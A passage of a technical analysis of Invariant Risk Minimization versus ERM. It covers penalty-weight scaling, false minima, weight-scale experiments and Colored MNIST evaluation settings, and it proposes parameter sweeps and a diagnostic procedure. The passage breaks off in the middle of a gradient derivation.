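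They solved ERM exactly and also trained it with stochastic gradient descent, and the two solutions performed equally well. Small weights therefore don't stop an ordinary optimiser from finding ERM's solution. IRM could still have an optimisation problem, because its objective is non-convex. If the scale matters, it could affect more than one method, since *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* lists several later methods that build on the IRMv1 penalty.

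Xiao and Madhyastha suggest that IRM does worse when the true weights are far from the dummy classifier. This does not follow from the objective, because Φ can contain weights of any size. If the true weight on X₁ is 0.1, then Φ = 0.1·X₁ is the correct predictor, the best multiplier for it is 1 in every environment, and the penalty is zero, just as it is when the true weight is 1. So the scale must affect the result in some other way.

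### The penalty weight depends on the units

Suppose we multiply the target by a constant c, as when converting metres to centimetres, and multiply the model's output by the same constant. Every error is then c times as large, so the squared-error risk is c² times as large. The gradient in the penalty, twice the average of Φ(Φ − Y), also grows by c², and squaring it makes the penalty grow by c⁴:

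$$c^2R^e+\lambda\,c^4\,\|\nabla R^e\|^2 \;=\; c^2\left(R^e+\lambda c^2\,\|\nabla R^e\|^2\right).$$

The factor c² outside the brackets does not affect which model is best, but the penalty weight inside the brackets has changed from λ to λc². An experimenter who keeps λ fixed while reducing the target by a factor of 3.5, from 0.35 to 0.1, therefore effectively weakens the penalty by a factor of 12.25.

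This is a real flaw in a fixed-λ comparison, but it doesn't by itself explain why IRM did worse than ERM. A weaker penalty moves IRMv1 towards ERM, so we'd expect IRM to lose its advantage and perform about as well as ERM. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) reports this kind of failure in a classification problem where invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy and spurious ones 99.8% on familiar data. Training was unstable and frequently collapsed to the ERM solution unless λ and the learning rate were carefully tuned. An intermediate penalty could still do worse than no penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRMv1 can generalise worse than ERM even on very simple problems, and Xiao and Madhyastha mention this as a possible link to their result. But that would be a fault in the objective, and the change of units would only reveal it.

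The factor of twelve also overstates how much the target's variance changed in the experiment, because shrinking the weight matrices shrinks the part of the target that comes from the causes, but not the noise. Suppose ten causes feed each coordinate of the target, and the causes and the noise have equal variance. The variance of each coordinate is then proportional to 1 + 10 × 0.35² ≈ 2.2 at the larger scale and 1 + 10 × 0.1² = 1.1 at the smaller, so it only halves.

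In the three-variable example, smaller weights can even make the choice of λ easier. Write the equations with two adjustable weights:

$$Y = wX_1+\text{noise of variance }\sigma^2,\qquad X_2=cY+\text{noise of variance }1 .$$

Setting w = c = 1 gives the original example, where the invariant predictor beats the pooled one only if λ is above about 41. Reducing w to 0.1 does not change this threshold, because both predictors account for the contribution of X₁ equally well. Reducing c to 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 1.5, because X₂ is then less useful and the pooled predictor has a smaller advantage for the penalty to overcome.

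### The zero predictor

The model that always outputs zero also has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, so only the risk term rules it out. For linear models with squared error, Arjovsky and colleagues described the weights that satisfy the penalty's condition in one environment as an ellipsoid. The ellipsoids for different environments all meet at the all-zero solution and at any useful solutions. They noted that this makes the result sensitive to where training starts.

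The risk term guards well against the zero solution only if the signal is strong. In the example, the correct predictor wX₁ has an error of σ² and the zero predictor has an error of (1 + w²)σ². Choosing zero therefore raises the error by 100% when w = 1, by 12% when w = 0.35, and by 1% when w = 0.1.

A one-input model shows how training can get stuck. Let the model be αX₁, with the correct value α = w. Apart from a constant, the IRMv1 objective over the two environments is

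$$30\,(w-\alpha)^2+2000\,\lambda\,\alpha^2(w-\alpha)^2 .$$

Both terms are zero at α = w, but the penalty term is also zero at α = 0, and it rises and falls between these points. If λw² is greater than 0.12, this creates a second, false minimum between zero and a quarter of the true weight, and gradient descent that starts from zero will stop there. The threshold for λ is therefore 0.12 when w = 1, about 1 when w = 0.35, and 12 when w = 0.1.

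For a fixed λ, smaller true weights make this trap less likely, by the same c² rule as before, but they also make it harder to notice. At λ = 100, the trap exists at all three scales. A model stuck near zero then has almost twice the error of the correct model at w = 1, which any validation set will reveal. At w = 0.1, the difference is about 1%, which sampling noise could hide, so the experimenter might well keep the stuck model. Xiao and Madhyastha also suspect local minima, which they say IRM reaches easily when λ is badly tuned.

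The starting point may explain why true weights of one favour IRM. The published code starts training with a weight of one on every input. If the true weights on the causes are also one, these weights start out correct, and IRM only has to remove the weights on the effects. In the one-input model, gradient descent from α = 1 reaches the correct answer whenever w is between 0 and 2. If w is negative, the weight has to pass through zero and can get stuck just beyond it. Gaussian weights centred on zero are negative half the time, but this is true at both 0.35 and 0.1, so the sign of the weights can't explain why IRM won at one scale and lost at the other.

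### A weaker spurious link

Xiao and Madhyastha shrank the weights from target to effects along with the weights from causes to target. This makes the test easier for ERM, because the spurious features carry less information and ERM has less reason to use them. With w = 1, ERM's weights in a single environment are

$$\frac{1}{c^2\sigma^2+1}\ \text{ on } X_1,\qquad \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{c^2\sigma^2+1}\ \text{ on } X_2 .$$

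| Link c | σ² | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | ERM's error | Error of X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 9.09 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.833 | 1.667 | 16.67 | 20 |

When c falls from 1 to 0.1, ERM's weight on X₁ rises from almost nothing to nearly the correct value. Using X₂ then reduces the training error by only 9% and 17%, down from 91% and 95%. The weight on X₂ does not shrink, and in the noisier environment it grows. A weaker link means that each unit of X₂ corresponds to a larger change in Y, so the regression gives X₂ a larger coefficient even though X₂ contributes less to the prediction.

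The reverse happens when the link is strong, and this affects an argument in the paper. Xiao and Madhyastha point out that noise in the effects is noise in an input, which pulls a regression weight towards zero. They therefore expected large weights from target to effects to produce small weights on the spurious features, so that a model would seem to ignore them. A preliminary run with weights of scale 1 was consistent with this, and they concluded that a small range of scales was enough. But a model can rely heavily on a feature that has a small coefficient. With c = 10 and the two environments pooled, ERM's weight on X₂ is only 0.10, yet the X₂ term recovers 99.9% of the noise in the target because X₂ is so large. At c = 1 the weight is 0.94 and the term recovers 94%. At c = 0.1 the weight is 1.30 and the term recovers only 13%.

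The test should therefore include large scales. Guo, Zhang and colleagues also found, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, that IRM's performance can drop sharply when the link between spurious features and the label is strong.

The table below gives average errors for the two weights in the environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, after shuffling X₂ as Aubin and colleagues do in their tests. ERM trains on the pooled, unshuffled data.

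| Cause to target, w | Target to effect, c | ERM | Always zero | Correct weight on X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55.4 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 17.5 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 29.3 | 15.2 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 15.0 |

Weakening the link to the effects removes most of ERM's disadvantage, and weakening the link from the causes makes the zero predictor almost as good as the correct one. Xiao and Madhyastha changed both at once, which corresponds to moving from the first row to the last. ERM's excess error over the correct predictor falls from 40 to 2, so even a perfect invariant method can improve on ERM by much less.

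In the last row, the zero predictor still does better than ERM, so collapse to zero doesn't explain why a method would lose to ERM there. It would explain the loss if the test left X₂ unshuffled, because ERM's average error would then be 13.0. It would also explain the loss if the experimenter looked only at the weights on the causes, where the true value is 0.1, ERM gives 0.087 and the zero predictor gives 0.

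Less noise in training also changes how models compare with ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues used environments in which the changing noise has standard deviations of 0.2, 2 and 5. Suppose we train on the first two and test on the third with X₂ shuffled, keeping w = c = 0.1. The correct predictor has an error of 25, ERM exceeds it by 0.05, and the zero predictor exceeds it by 0.25. A collapsed model therefore now loses to ERM. So does any version of IRM whose weights are more than slightly wrong, because even the correct weights would reduce ERM's error by only 0.2%. With w = c = 1, ERM exceeds the correct predictor by 34 in the same environment, and a rather poor version of IRM could still beat it.

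Two of the explanations together therefore most likely account for the reversal. ERM made little error because the spurious features were weak, and IRM did worse because its solution was imperfect or partly collapsed. The change in the effective penalty weight may have contributed by making a badly chosen λ worse. The published results can't confirm this, because every weight changed together.

### A sweep that separates the explanations

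Changing one setting at a time from a common starting configuration solves this problem. This requires separate sweeps for the weights from causes to target, the weights from target to effects, each of the two noise levels, and λ.

| What varies | What to look for | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the finished target, including its noise | IRM's relative error changes, and multiplying λ by 1/c² restores it | The effective penalty weight matters |
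| Weights from causes to target | IRM's predictions shrink faster than the correct ones | Collapse towards zero |
| Weights from target to effects | ERM approaches the oracle while IRM barely changes | ERM has less to get wrong |
| Noise in the target, then noise in the effects | The ranking changes with the weights held fixed | The ratio of signal to noise matters more than the weights |
| λ, starting from zero | IRM loses only outside a certain range | Poor tuning |
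| Starting weights, including their signs | The final model depends on the start | False minima |

For the weight sweeps, it's best to draw one standard-Gaussian matrix per repetition and multiply it by each scale in turn. This changes the size of the weights but not their directions, so a lucky or unlucky draw affects every scale alike. Steps of roughly threefold, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, would cover the two published scales and extend well beyond them. If the target scaled in proportion to the weights, the best λ would change by a factor of 10,000 over this range, so a grid of λ values that suits one end could miss the best value at the other. The grid should also include λ = 0, which reduces IRM to ERM. If IRM still did worse than ERM, that would suggest a problem with the optimiser or the selection rule.

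A *normalised-target control* repeats the sweep with the target divided by its standard deviation. This exactly removes the effect of units on λ, since the derivation above holds for any rescaling of the whole target. The other explanations remain possible, because dividing by a constant changes neither the share of the target that the causes explain nor how informative the effects are. If IRM still does worse than ERM at the small scale, the difference is not due to units.

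The divisor has to be a single number, calculated from the pooled training data and used in every environment. Normalising each environment separately can destroy the invariance the test is supposed to contain. Suppose that Y = X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and that X₁ has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 5 in another. The true weight is 1 in both. Normalising X₁ and Y within each environment changes the weight to 0.20 in the first and 0.98 in the second, so a method that correctly looks for invariance will reject X₁.

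The inputs need a similar control. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2025) examines algorithms that try to recover which variables cause which. In the synthetic data commonly used to test them, variances tend to increase from causes to effects, and several popular algorithms exploit this pattern, which real data may not share. The three-variable example has the same pattern, with variances of 10, 20 and 21 for X₁, Y and X₂ in the first environment. IRMv1 does not look for a causal ordering, but the effects of its starting weights and optimiser depend on the scale of each input, so a result that disappears when all inputs have equal variance may be due to the choice of units.

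Sweeping one setting at a time can still miss combinations. In the table of shuffled errors, the zero predictor does worse than ERM in only one of the four rows, where the signal from the causes is strong and the link to the effects is weak. A sweep that shrinks both matrices together never includes that combination. A small grid over the two scales would include it and add little computing time, since linear models like these train in seconds.

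Each run should record the shuffled test error, the oracle's error, and the variance of the model's predictions relative to the oracle's. The relative variance shows whether the model's predictions have collapsed. Multiplying the weights on the effects by the spread of those effects gives a fairer measure of the model's reliance on them than the weights alone.

### Weighing the reversal

The results are consistent across the four settings, which makes a fluke less likely, but the experiment covers only two scales and tests only one method besides ERM. Xiao and Madhyastha present the results only as charts and do not describe how they chose λ, which matters a great deal here for the reasons above. Arjovsky and colleagues had selected it on the environment with the most noise. Xiao and Madhyastha also point to an informal replication, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, whose author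 stopped training once accuracy was acceptable on all environments, including the test set. The author admitted that this was not good practice and asked readers to suggest hyperparameters that would make training stable.

The first linear unit test provides contrary evidence. Aubin and colleagues specify standard-Gaussian weights for that problem in their paper, and IRMv1 beat ERM in all three environments.

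| Environment | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle | Share of ERM's excess error that IRMv1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 90% |
| Second | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.27 | 76% |
| Third | 24.22 | 21.27 | 19.93 | 69% |

Taken at face value, this shows that IRMv1 can do well with weights much larger than those of Xiao and Madhyastha, and that the true weights need not be exactly one. However, the reported errors suggest that the weights were smaller than the printed equations imply. The oracle's errors are close to 5 × 0.1², 5 × 1.5² and 5 × 2², or 0.05, 11.25 and 20, as we would expect if the code used the printed noise variances as standard deviations and left out the final rescaling of the target. If so, and if we assume that the random matrices stretch all directions equally, ERM's error in the third environment should be about 200 for weights of scale 1 and about 25 for weights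 of scale 0.2. The reported error is 24.2.

If this is right, IRMv1 succeeded at a scale between the two that Xiao and Madhyastha tried, and closer to the one where it failed. Any reversal would have to occur between 0.2 and 0.1, or depend on tuning and other details that differ between the two experiments. The missing rescaling would also have made the target five times smaller, which weakens the penalty by a factor of 25 for the same λ.

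No one seems to have directly replicated the scale experiment. De Bartolomeis and colleagues solved one of the six linear problems just by tuning better, so the most useful next experiment is to sweep the penalty weight λ at each scale. This would show whether IRM loses at a scale of 0.1 for every λ or only for the values that Xiao and Madhyastha used.

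## Varying the test environment and the training settings

An image test fixes many more settings than a linear problem does. The usual Colored MNIST experiment has one pair of training environments, one test environment, one batch size and one network, and many later papers copied these choices from Arjovsky and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2023) varied several of these settings in a comparison of seven invariance-learning methods, both the ranking of the methods and the size of the differences between them changed.

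### Nineteen test environments instead of one

In the usual test environment, the colour disagrees with the label on 90% of the images. Zhang and colleagues found that IRM-Game performed best there, followed by Fishr, a 2022 method that penalises differences between environments in the variance of the gradients, and then IRMv1. When they tested the same trained models on images that differed only in colour, with the colour disagreeing with the label on fewer than 40% of them, the order was reversed.

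To address this, they test every model in 19 environments, in which the share of disagreeing colours rises from 5% to 95% in steps of five points. They report the *average accuracy* over the 19 environments and the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the best and worst accuracy.

Some arithmetic shows what these numbers measure. Write a for a model's accuracy on images whose colour agrees with the label, and d for its accuracy on images whose colour disagrees. If the colour disagrees on a share β of the images, the model's accuracy is

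$$A(\beta)=(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,d .$$

This accuracy is linear in β and the 19 values of β are symmetric around 0.5, so the average accuracy equals the accuracy at β = 0.5, where colour is unrelated to the label. The average therefore measures the same thing as shuffling the spurious features in the linear unit tests. The accuracy gap is 0.9 times the difference between a and d, so it measures how much the model's accuracy depends on colour.

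For a predictor that uses only colour, a is 100% and d is zero. Its accuracy falls from 95% in the first environment to 5% in the last, which gives an average of 50% and a gap of 90 points. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 49.2% and a gap of 90.7 points for ERM, so their ERM model had learned almost nothing except colour. (The formula doesn't allow a gap above 90, and the extra 0.7 points presumably come from random variation in the test sets.)

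The same formula gives the scores of some other simple predictors:

| Predictor | Accuracy at β = 0.9 | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect use of shape alone | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Colour alone, as in training | 10% | 50% | 90 |
| Colour alone, reversed | 90% | 50% | 90 |
| Ignores colour, misreads about one digit in six | 66.9% | 66.9% | 0 |
| Reads digits perfectly, but goes by colour on one image in eight | 66.9% | 71.9% | 11.3 |

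Both the average and the gap are needed, because a coin toss has the same average as a model that uses only colour and the same gap as a model that uses shape perfectly. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* notes more generally that random predictions are invariant across environments but useless.

The last two rows describe two models that could each have produced IRM's original test score of 66.9%. Using the original training settings, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 67.1% and a gap of 3.4 points for IRMv1. These results are much closer to those of the model that ignores colour and misreads digits. Most of IRMv1's shortfall against a greyscale model, which averaged 73.4%, therefore seems to come from learning shape badly.

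### Why IRM-Game won the usual test

With the original training settings, IRM-Game had the largest gap of the seven methods and nearly the lowest average, yet it came first of the three at β = 0.9. Accuracy changes linearly with β, so a model with a given average and gap can have only two possible accuracies at any β, one if accuracy rises with β and the other if it falls.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap | At β = 0.9 if the line falls | At β = 0.9 if it rises |
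|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 | 65.6% | 68.7% |
| Fishr | 67.5% | 4.4 | 65.5% | 69.4% |
| IRM-Game | 65.7% | 8.8 | 61.8% | 69.6% |

IRM-Game can rank first only if its line rises, meaning it does better when colour is misleading. This calculation assumes that the line slopes the same way in all ten runs of a method. If so, IRM-Game learned to treat colour partly as evidence *against* the label it accompanied in training. That is still reliance on a spurious feature, but it improves accuracy on a test set where most colours are reversed.

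The problem is visible in the worst environment, where the score is half a gap below the average, at about 61% for IRM-Game and 65% for IRMv1. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, warn that averages over domains can hide worst-case performance, which they consider arguably the more meaningful measure. In *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025), for example, IRM scores 65.2%, 63.7% and 10.0% on Colored MNIST with a different environment held out each time. The average of 46.3% obscures that IRM does reasonably well in two environments and fails in the third.

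### How large a gap has to be

Even a perfectly invariant model will have a small gap, because test sets are finite. The greyscale model receives no colour information, so its gap of 0.3 points in the same study is due to chance alone. Without such a reference, a small gap is hard to interpret.

Accuracy differences between test environments are noisier when the test sets are small. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a text version of Colored MNIST from sentences in film reviews. They added a full stop to most positive sentences and an exclamation mark to most negative ones, and reversed the pattern in one of three test sets. Across the three sets, ERM's accuracy ranged from 30.4% to 81.8% and IRMv1's from 57.7% to 62.1%. A reference model that never saw the added punctuation had a wider range than IRMv1, from 58.7% to 65.8%. Each test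 set had only about 290 sentences, which gives a single accuracy a standard error of nearly three points, so a gap of four points doesn't show that a model relies on punctuation.

On Colored MNIST, two test sets can replace the 19 environments. One has only agreeing colours and the other only disagreeing colours, so they give a and d directly, and the formula then gives the accuracy in every other environment. This works because only the share of disagreeing colours differs between environments. In data where other properties change too, accuracy may not follow a straight line, and intermediate environments provide new information.

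Some recent work on text varies the test environment in a similar way. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study documents from two sources, such as two hospitals, where the source predicts the label in training but the link between them changes later. Their software resamples the data to create test sets in which this link differs more and more from training, and it includes IRM among 19 algorithms. Other work still uses the single reversed test, such as *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025), which compares variants of IRM on Colored MNIST at β = 0.9.

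### Batch size

The *batch size* is the number of training examples that the optimiser uses for each update of the model. Arjovsky and colleagues used all 50,000 training images for every update, and most later methods kept this choice. Zhang and colleagues compared it with batches of about 1,000 images. Their seven methods include three not described so far:

- IRMv0 is their own generalisation of IRMv1. It trains the classifier w along with the representation and penalises the gradient with respect to all of the classifier's weights.
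- Bayesian IRM (BIRM) and SparseIRM, both from 2022, are meant to make IRM work better with large networks.

The table gives their results over the 19 test environments.

| Method | Average accuracy, full batch | Average accuracy, small batch | Gap, full batch | Gap, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13% | 68.33% | 3.43 | 2.04 |
| IRMv0 | 65.39% | 68.37% | 4.69 | 1.32 |
| IRM-Game | 65.69% | 67.73% | 8.75 | 1.67 |
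| REx | 67.42% | 68.42% | 3.76 | 1.65 |
| BIRM | 67.93% | 68.71% | 3.81 | 1.35 |
| SparseIRM | 67.72% | 68.81% | 3.65 | 1.72 |
| Fishr | 67.49% | 68.69% | 4.37 | 2.13 |

The best and worst methods differ by 2.5 points with full batches and by 1.1 points with small batches, or 0.5 without IRM-Game. IRMv0 improves most, from 65.4% to 68.4%, which moves it from last place to nearly level with IRMv1 and REx. IRM-Game's gap shrinks from 8.75 to 1.67 points, so its unusual dependence on colour came largely from the training settings.

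These results weaken the claim that a newer variant is better. With full batches, BIRM beats IRMv1 by 0.8 points, but the change in training alone raises IRMv1's score by 1.2 points, above every full-batch result in the table. Researchers who trained a new method with small batches and copied IRMv1's score from an earlier paper could report an improvement that the new method did not cause.

Some of the remaining differences are larger than noise. SparseIRM's lead of 0.5 points over IRMv1 with small batches is about four standard errors, going by the reported variation between ten runs. But the order reverses on Colored FMNIST, a similar task that replaces the digits with pictures of clothing. There, IRMv1 leads SparseIRM by 0.5 points, and IRMv0 has the highest average of the seven methods. The study also gives three different full-batch averages for Fishr on Colored MNIST (67.05%, 67.49%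 and 67.88%), a discrepancy larger than most of the differences between methods with small batches.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisier updates that small batches produce, which can help training escape from poor local optima. They also tried three existing techniques for training with large batches. The best was sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. It increased the average over the seven methods from 67.0% to 67.6%, while small batches increased it to 68.4%.

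However, the comparison changes more than the batch size. The full-batch runs use the original hyperparameters, while the small-batch runs use hyperparameters retuned for each method. A full-batch run makes one update in each of its 500 epochs (passes through the data), for a total of 500. A small-batch run makes about 49 updates in each of its 200 epochs, for a total of roughly 9,800. The small-batch models therefore received about 20 times as many updates, although they processed fewer images overall.

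Part of the gain from changing the batch size could come from making more updates. Choe and colleagues always trained with full batches, and on a version of Colored MNIST without label noise, IRMv1 needed about 10,000 updates before its loss and penalty stopped falling. To isolate the effect of batch size, an experimenter would have to keep the number of updates fixed and tune equally for both batch sizes.

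Evidence from 2025 is limited. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) varied the batch size in one step of a different method between 32 and 128, and accuracy on Colored MNIST changed by at most 0.3 points. Exact batch size may therefore matter little once batches are small, but the test did not include batches of thousands. *DivIL* (2025) still used the old settings, taking its Colored MNIST configuration almost unchanged from the published Fishr code, with batches of 25,000 images and 390 units per layer.

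### Network width

That width of 390 comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, whose network for Colored MNIST has two hidden layers of 390 units. When Zhang and colleagues varied the width, nearly all methods lost accuracy above 390, including their own. From about 800 units upwards, BIRM, SparseIRM and their own method held up best. They published these results only as a chart. They also do not describe retuning the hyperparameters for each width, so part of the decline could come from using hyperparameters that suit the usual 390-unit network.

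There is also reason to expect a decline, because a larger network can more easily memorise the training set, including the quarter of the labels that the task flips at random. With the usual images of 14 × 14 pixels in two colour channels, a network has about 306,000 parameters at 390 units per layer and about 956,000 at 800, for 50,000 training images. Once a model fits every training label with high confidence, rescaling its output hardly changes the loss in any environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero whichever features the model uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* likewise argues that excess parameters make the penalty depend even more on having varied environments.

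A narrower network doesn't seem to lower accuracy. With 256 units, Choe and colleagues got 66.2% for IRMv1 in one experiment and 67.6% in another with the same data settings, compared with 66.9% in the original paper. Their two results differ by 1.4 points, which is another reason to be careful with differences of about a point between papers.

### Training environments and label noise

The settings of the training data can have much larger effects. Choe and colleagues varied the difference between the two training environments while keeping the colour misleading on 20% of the pooled images. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the environments differed at all, and it beat chance once the difference reached five percentage points. As the difference grew, its accuracy at β = 0.9 approached the greyscale model's 70.6%.

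*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* finds the same pattern. IRM scored 66.8% with the usual training environments, in which colour is misleading on 10% and 20% of the images, and 72.2% with 20% and 80%. But the second pair also makes the problem easier for ERM. If the environments are the same size, colour agrees with the label on half of the pooled images, so it doesn't help ERM predict the label. A high score with that pair therefore isn't evidence that the invariance penalty helped. Tan and colleagues found that in practice, too, removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline. A sweep should hold the pooled correlation fixed, as Choe and colleagues did, so that the shortcut stays useful to ERM.

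Adding more environments did not help in their study. They kept the extremes at 10% and 30% misleading colours and added environments in between. IRMv1's accuracy fell from 70.1% with two environments to 68.4% with ten. Zhang and colleagues likewise found an average of 68.3% for environments with 10% and 20%, and 67.1% after adding one with 15%. How far the environments differ seems to be what matters, at least when there is only one spurious feature.

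Label noise can change which method does better. In the usual task, the 25% of flipped labels make shape a weaker cue than colour. When Choe and colleagues removed the noise, ERM scored 92.7% at β = 0.9 and IRMv1 scored 91.0%, even with 20 times as many updates as usual. Zhang and colleagues tested an intermediate case with 10% label noise and 20% and 25% misleading colours, which Kamath and colleagues had identified as a failure case for IRMv1. ERM averaged 83.1% with a gap of 13.8 points, while IRMv1 averaged 76.9% with a gap of 27.7 points, so IRMv1 depended about twice as much on colour.

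Choe and colleagues also let the amount of label noise differ between the two training environments, so that shape was no longer perfectly invariant. A difference of five points did not hurt IRMv1's accuracy, which was 70.4%. At ten points, shape and colour varied equally between environments, and accuracy fell to about 50%. With larger differences, it moved towards ERM's. IRMv1 appears to favour whichever cue varies less, as it is trained to do, but this only helps if that cue is the right one.

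Methods also respond differently to more classes and to unbalanced training data. In the same study, IRMv1's accuracy fell from 67.6% with two classes to 62.0% with five and 58.6% with ten, while the greyscale model stayed near 72%. Zhang and colleagues made the classes, digits or colours unequally common in the training environments. REx and IRMv1 had practically tied on balanced data, but REx led by 0.9 to 1.3 points in the three unbalanced versions, a difference that would not have shown up in a benchmark with only balanced data. REx's lead fits the claim by Krueger and colleagues that it has an advantage when the distribution of the inputs shifts.

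### Small gains on photographs

Zhang and colleagues also propose their own method, BLOC-IRM, so they are not neutral judges of the others. BLOC-IRM modifies IRM-Game by averaging the classifiers for the separate environments into one after each update and adding the IRMv0 penalty. On Colored MNIST it has the highest average accuracy, 69.5%, and the smallest gap of any method trained on coloured images, 1.0 point.

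The gains are small on photographs and other realistic images. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise a smile and the spurious feature is hair colour. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Best earlier variant | BLOC-IRM | ERM's gap | BLOC-IRM's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
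| CelebA | 72.38% | 72.49% | 72.93% (BIRM) | 73.35% | 10.73 | 8.79 |
| VLCS | 63.23% | 62.72% | 63.44% (Fishr) | 63.62% | 12.39 | 11.55 |
| PACS | 69.95% | 68.93% | 70.21% (Fishr) | 70.31% | 14.32 | 14.73 |

BLOC-IRM beats ERM by 1.0 point on CelebA and by 0.4 points each on VLCS and PACS. On PACS, it beats Fishr by about one standard error, and its gap is larger than ERM's. IRMv1 does worse than ERM on both VLCS and PACS.

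On CelebA, ERM's gap of 10.7 points shows that it relied far less on hair colour than it had on colour in Colored MNIST, so an invariance method had less to correct. The VLCS and PACS averages don't isolate performance in the new domain, because the models trained on three of the four domains and were tested on all four. Three quarters of each average therefore comes from familiar domains. If BLOC-IRM only matched ERM on those, its lead in the new domain would be four times its average lead, or about 1.6 points on VLCS and 1.4 on PACS, but it could equally have no lead there. The accuracy gap on PACS is also harder to interpret, because sketches may be harder to recognise than photographs even for a model that uses no spurious features. PACS has no equivalent of the greyscale model that rules this out on Colored MNIST.

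### What to sweep first

When compute is limited, researchers should vary the test environment first, which requires no retraining. On Colored MNIST, it is enough to report accuracy separately for images whose colour agrees with the label and images whose colour disagrees with it.

What to vary next depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a method beats ERM, the most informative sweeps vary the difference between training environments and the amount of label noise, since these can remove or reverse the advantage. Three differences (5, 10 and 20 points) and two noise levels (0 and 25%) make six combinations. The amount of data is also worth reducing at least once, because *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests that invariance methods are most brittle when the environments differ little and the sample is small.

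If the claim is that a new variant beats IRMv1, the first settings to vary are batch size, number of updates and penalty weight. The penalty weight has no agreed value even on this one dataset. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000,000, *DivIL* about 91,000 and Choe and colleagues 10,000, while *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) searched between 50 and 5,000. Training also usually begins with a warm-up phase in which the penalty is weak, and the length of this phase is another setting to tune. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* observes, without a dedicated experiment, that starting with ordinary ERM training can probably replace the more delicate schedules, and that lowering the learning rate afterwards seems to make training more stable.

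These settings should vary together in a small grid, because the best value of one can depend on another. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative*, showed this for the learning rate and an exponent that controls how strongly the optimiser enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients. They trained a linear classifier with known stable and spurious features in 420 runs of ordinary training, without any invariance penalty, and tested each model in four environments. The exponent that gave the best accuracy across environments fell steadily from positive to negative as the learning rate rose. Sweeping the exponent at a single learning rate would therefore have found the best value only for that rate. The evidence that the two settings interact is stronger than the evidence that negative exponents help, because the gains from negative exponents were mostly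 below one point and each configuration ran with only one random seed.

Researchers can leave testing different network widths until later unless the claim concerns large models. If it does, two widths, such as 390 and 800 units, are enough to show whether accuracy falls as width increases, provided the penalty weight is retuned at the larger width.

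## Deciding what a pass or a failure shows

A sweep shows when a method stops working, but not why. The same bad score can have four causes:

- **Principle:** the method's definition of invariance does not suit the problem.
- **Objective:** the definition suits the problem, but the formula that the computer minimises departs from it.
- **Optimiser:** the formula is right, but training stops somewhere other than its minimum.
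- **Data:** there are too few environments or samples to single out the correct predictor.

An invariance-learning method can fail because its optimiser is poor or because its objective gives the wrong predictor a better score than the correct one. Better tuning can help only with the first kind of failure. On synthetic problems, experimenters can tell the two apart because they can calculate how the method should score the correct predictor.

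### Using the known solution

The diagnosis takes four steps:

1. Calculate from the equations, not from samples, whether the correct predictor meets the method's definition of invariance.
2. Evaluate the full training objective at the correct predictor and at the trained model, with the same data and penalty weight.
3. Start training at the correct predictor and see whether it stays there.
4. Add environments, and then samples, without changing anything else.

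| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The correct predictor violates the definition | Principle |
| A worse predictor also meets the definition, in every possible environment | Principle |
| The trained model violates the definition but has a lower objective than the correct predictor | Objective, or a penalty weight that is too small |
| The trained model has a higher objective than the correct predictor | Optimiser |
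| The trained model meets the definition in the training environments but not in new ones | Too few environments |
| The failure disappears with larger samples or exact expectations | Too few samples |

The third step starts training at the correct predictor. If training moves away from it while the objective falls, the objective is at fault. If training stays there, the correct predictor may still be only a local minimum, so the objective values from the second step are needed to tell whether it is. Because this run starts at the answer, its result is useful only for diagnosis and isn't a fair test of the method.

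Some problems have no finite solution to start from. In the cow problem, for example, larger weights on the animal features always lower the loss, so the experimenter should evaluate the correct rule with weights of several sizes.

### A principle that selects the wrong feature

IGA penalises differences in the risk gradient between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, derive it from a strict definition of invariance. The definition requires the whole distribution of the target given the invariant features to be the same in every environment. The three-variable example violates this requirement, because the noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

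The first two steps show what this does to IGA. For a predictor θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂, the two gradients are

$$-2\sigma^2(1-\theta_1-\theta_2)\quad\text{and}\quad -2\left[\sigma^2(1-\theta_1-\theta_2)+\sigma^2(1-\theta_2)-\theta_2\right].$$

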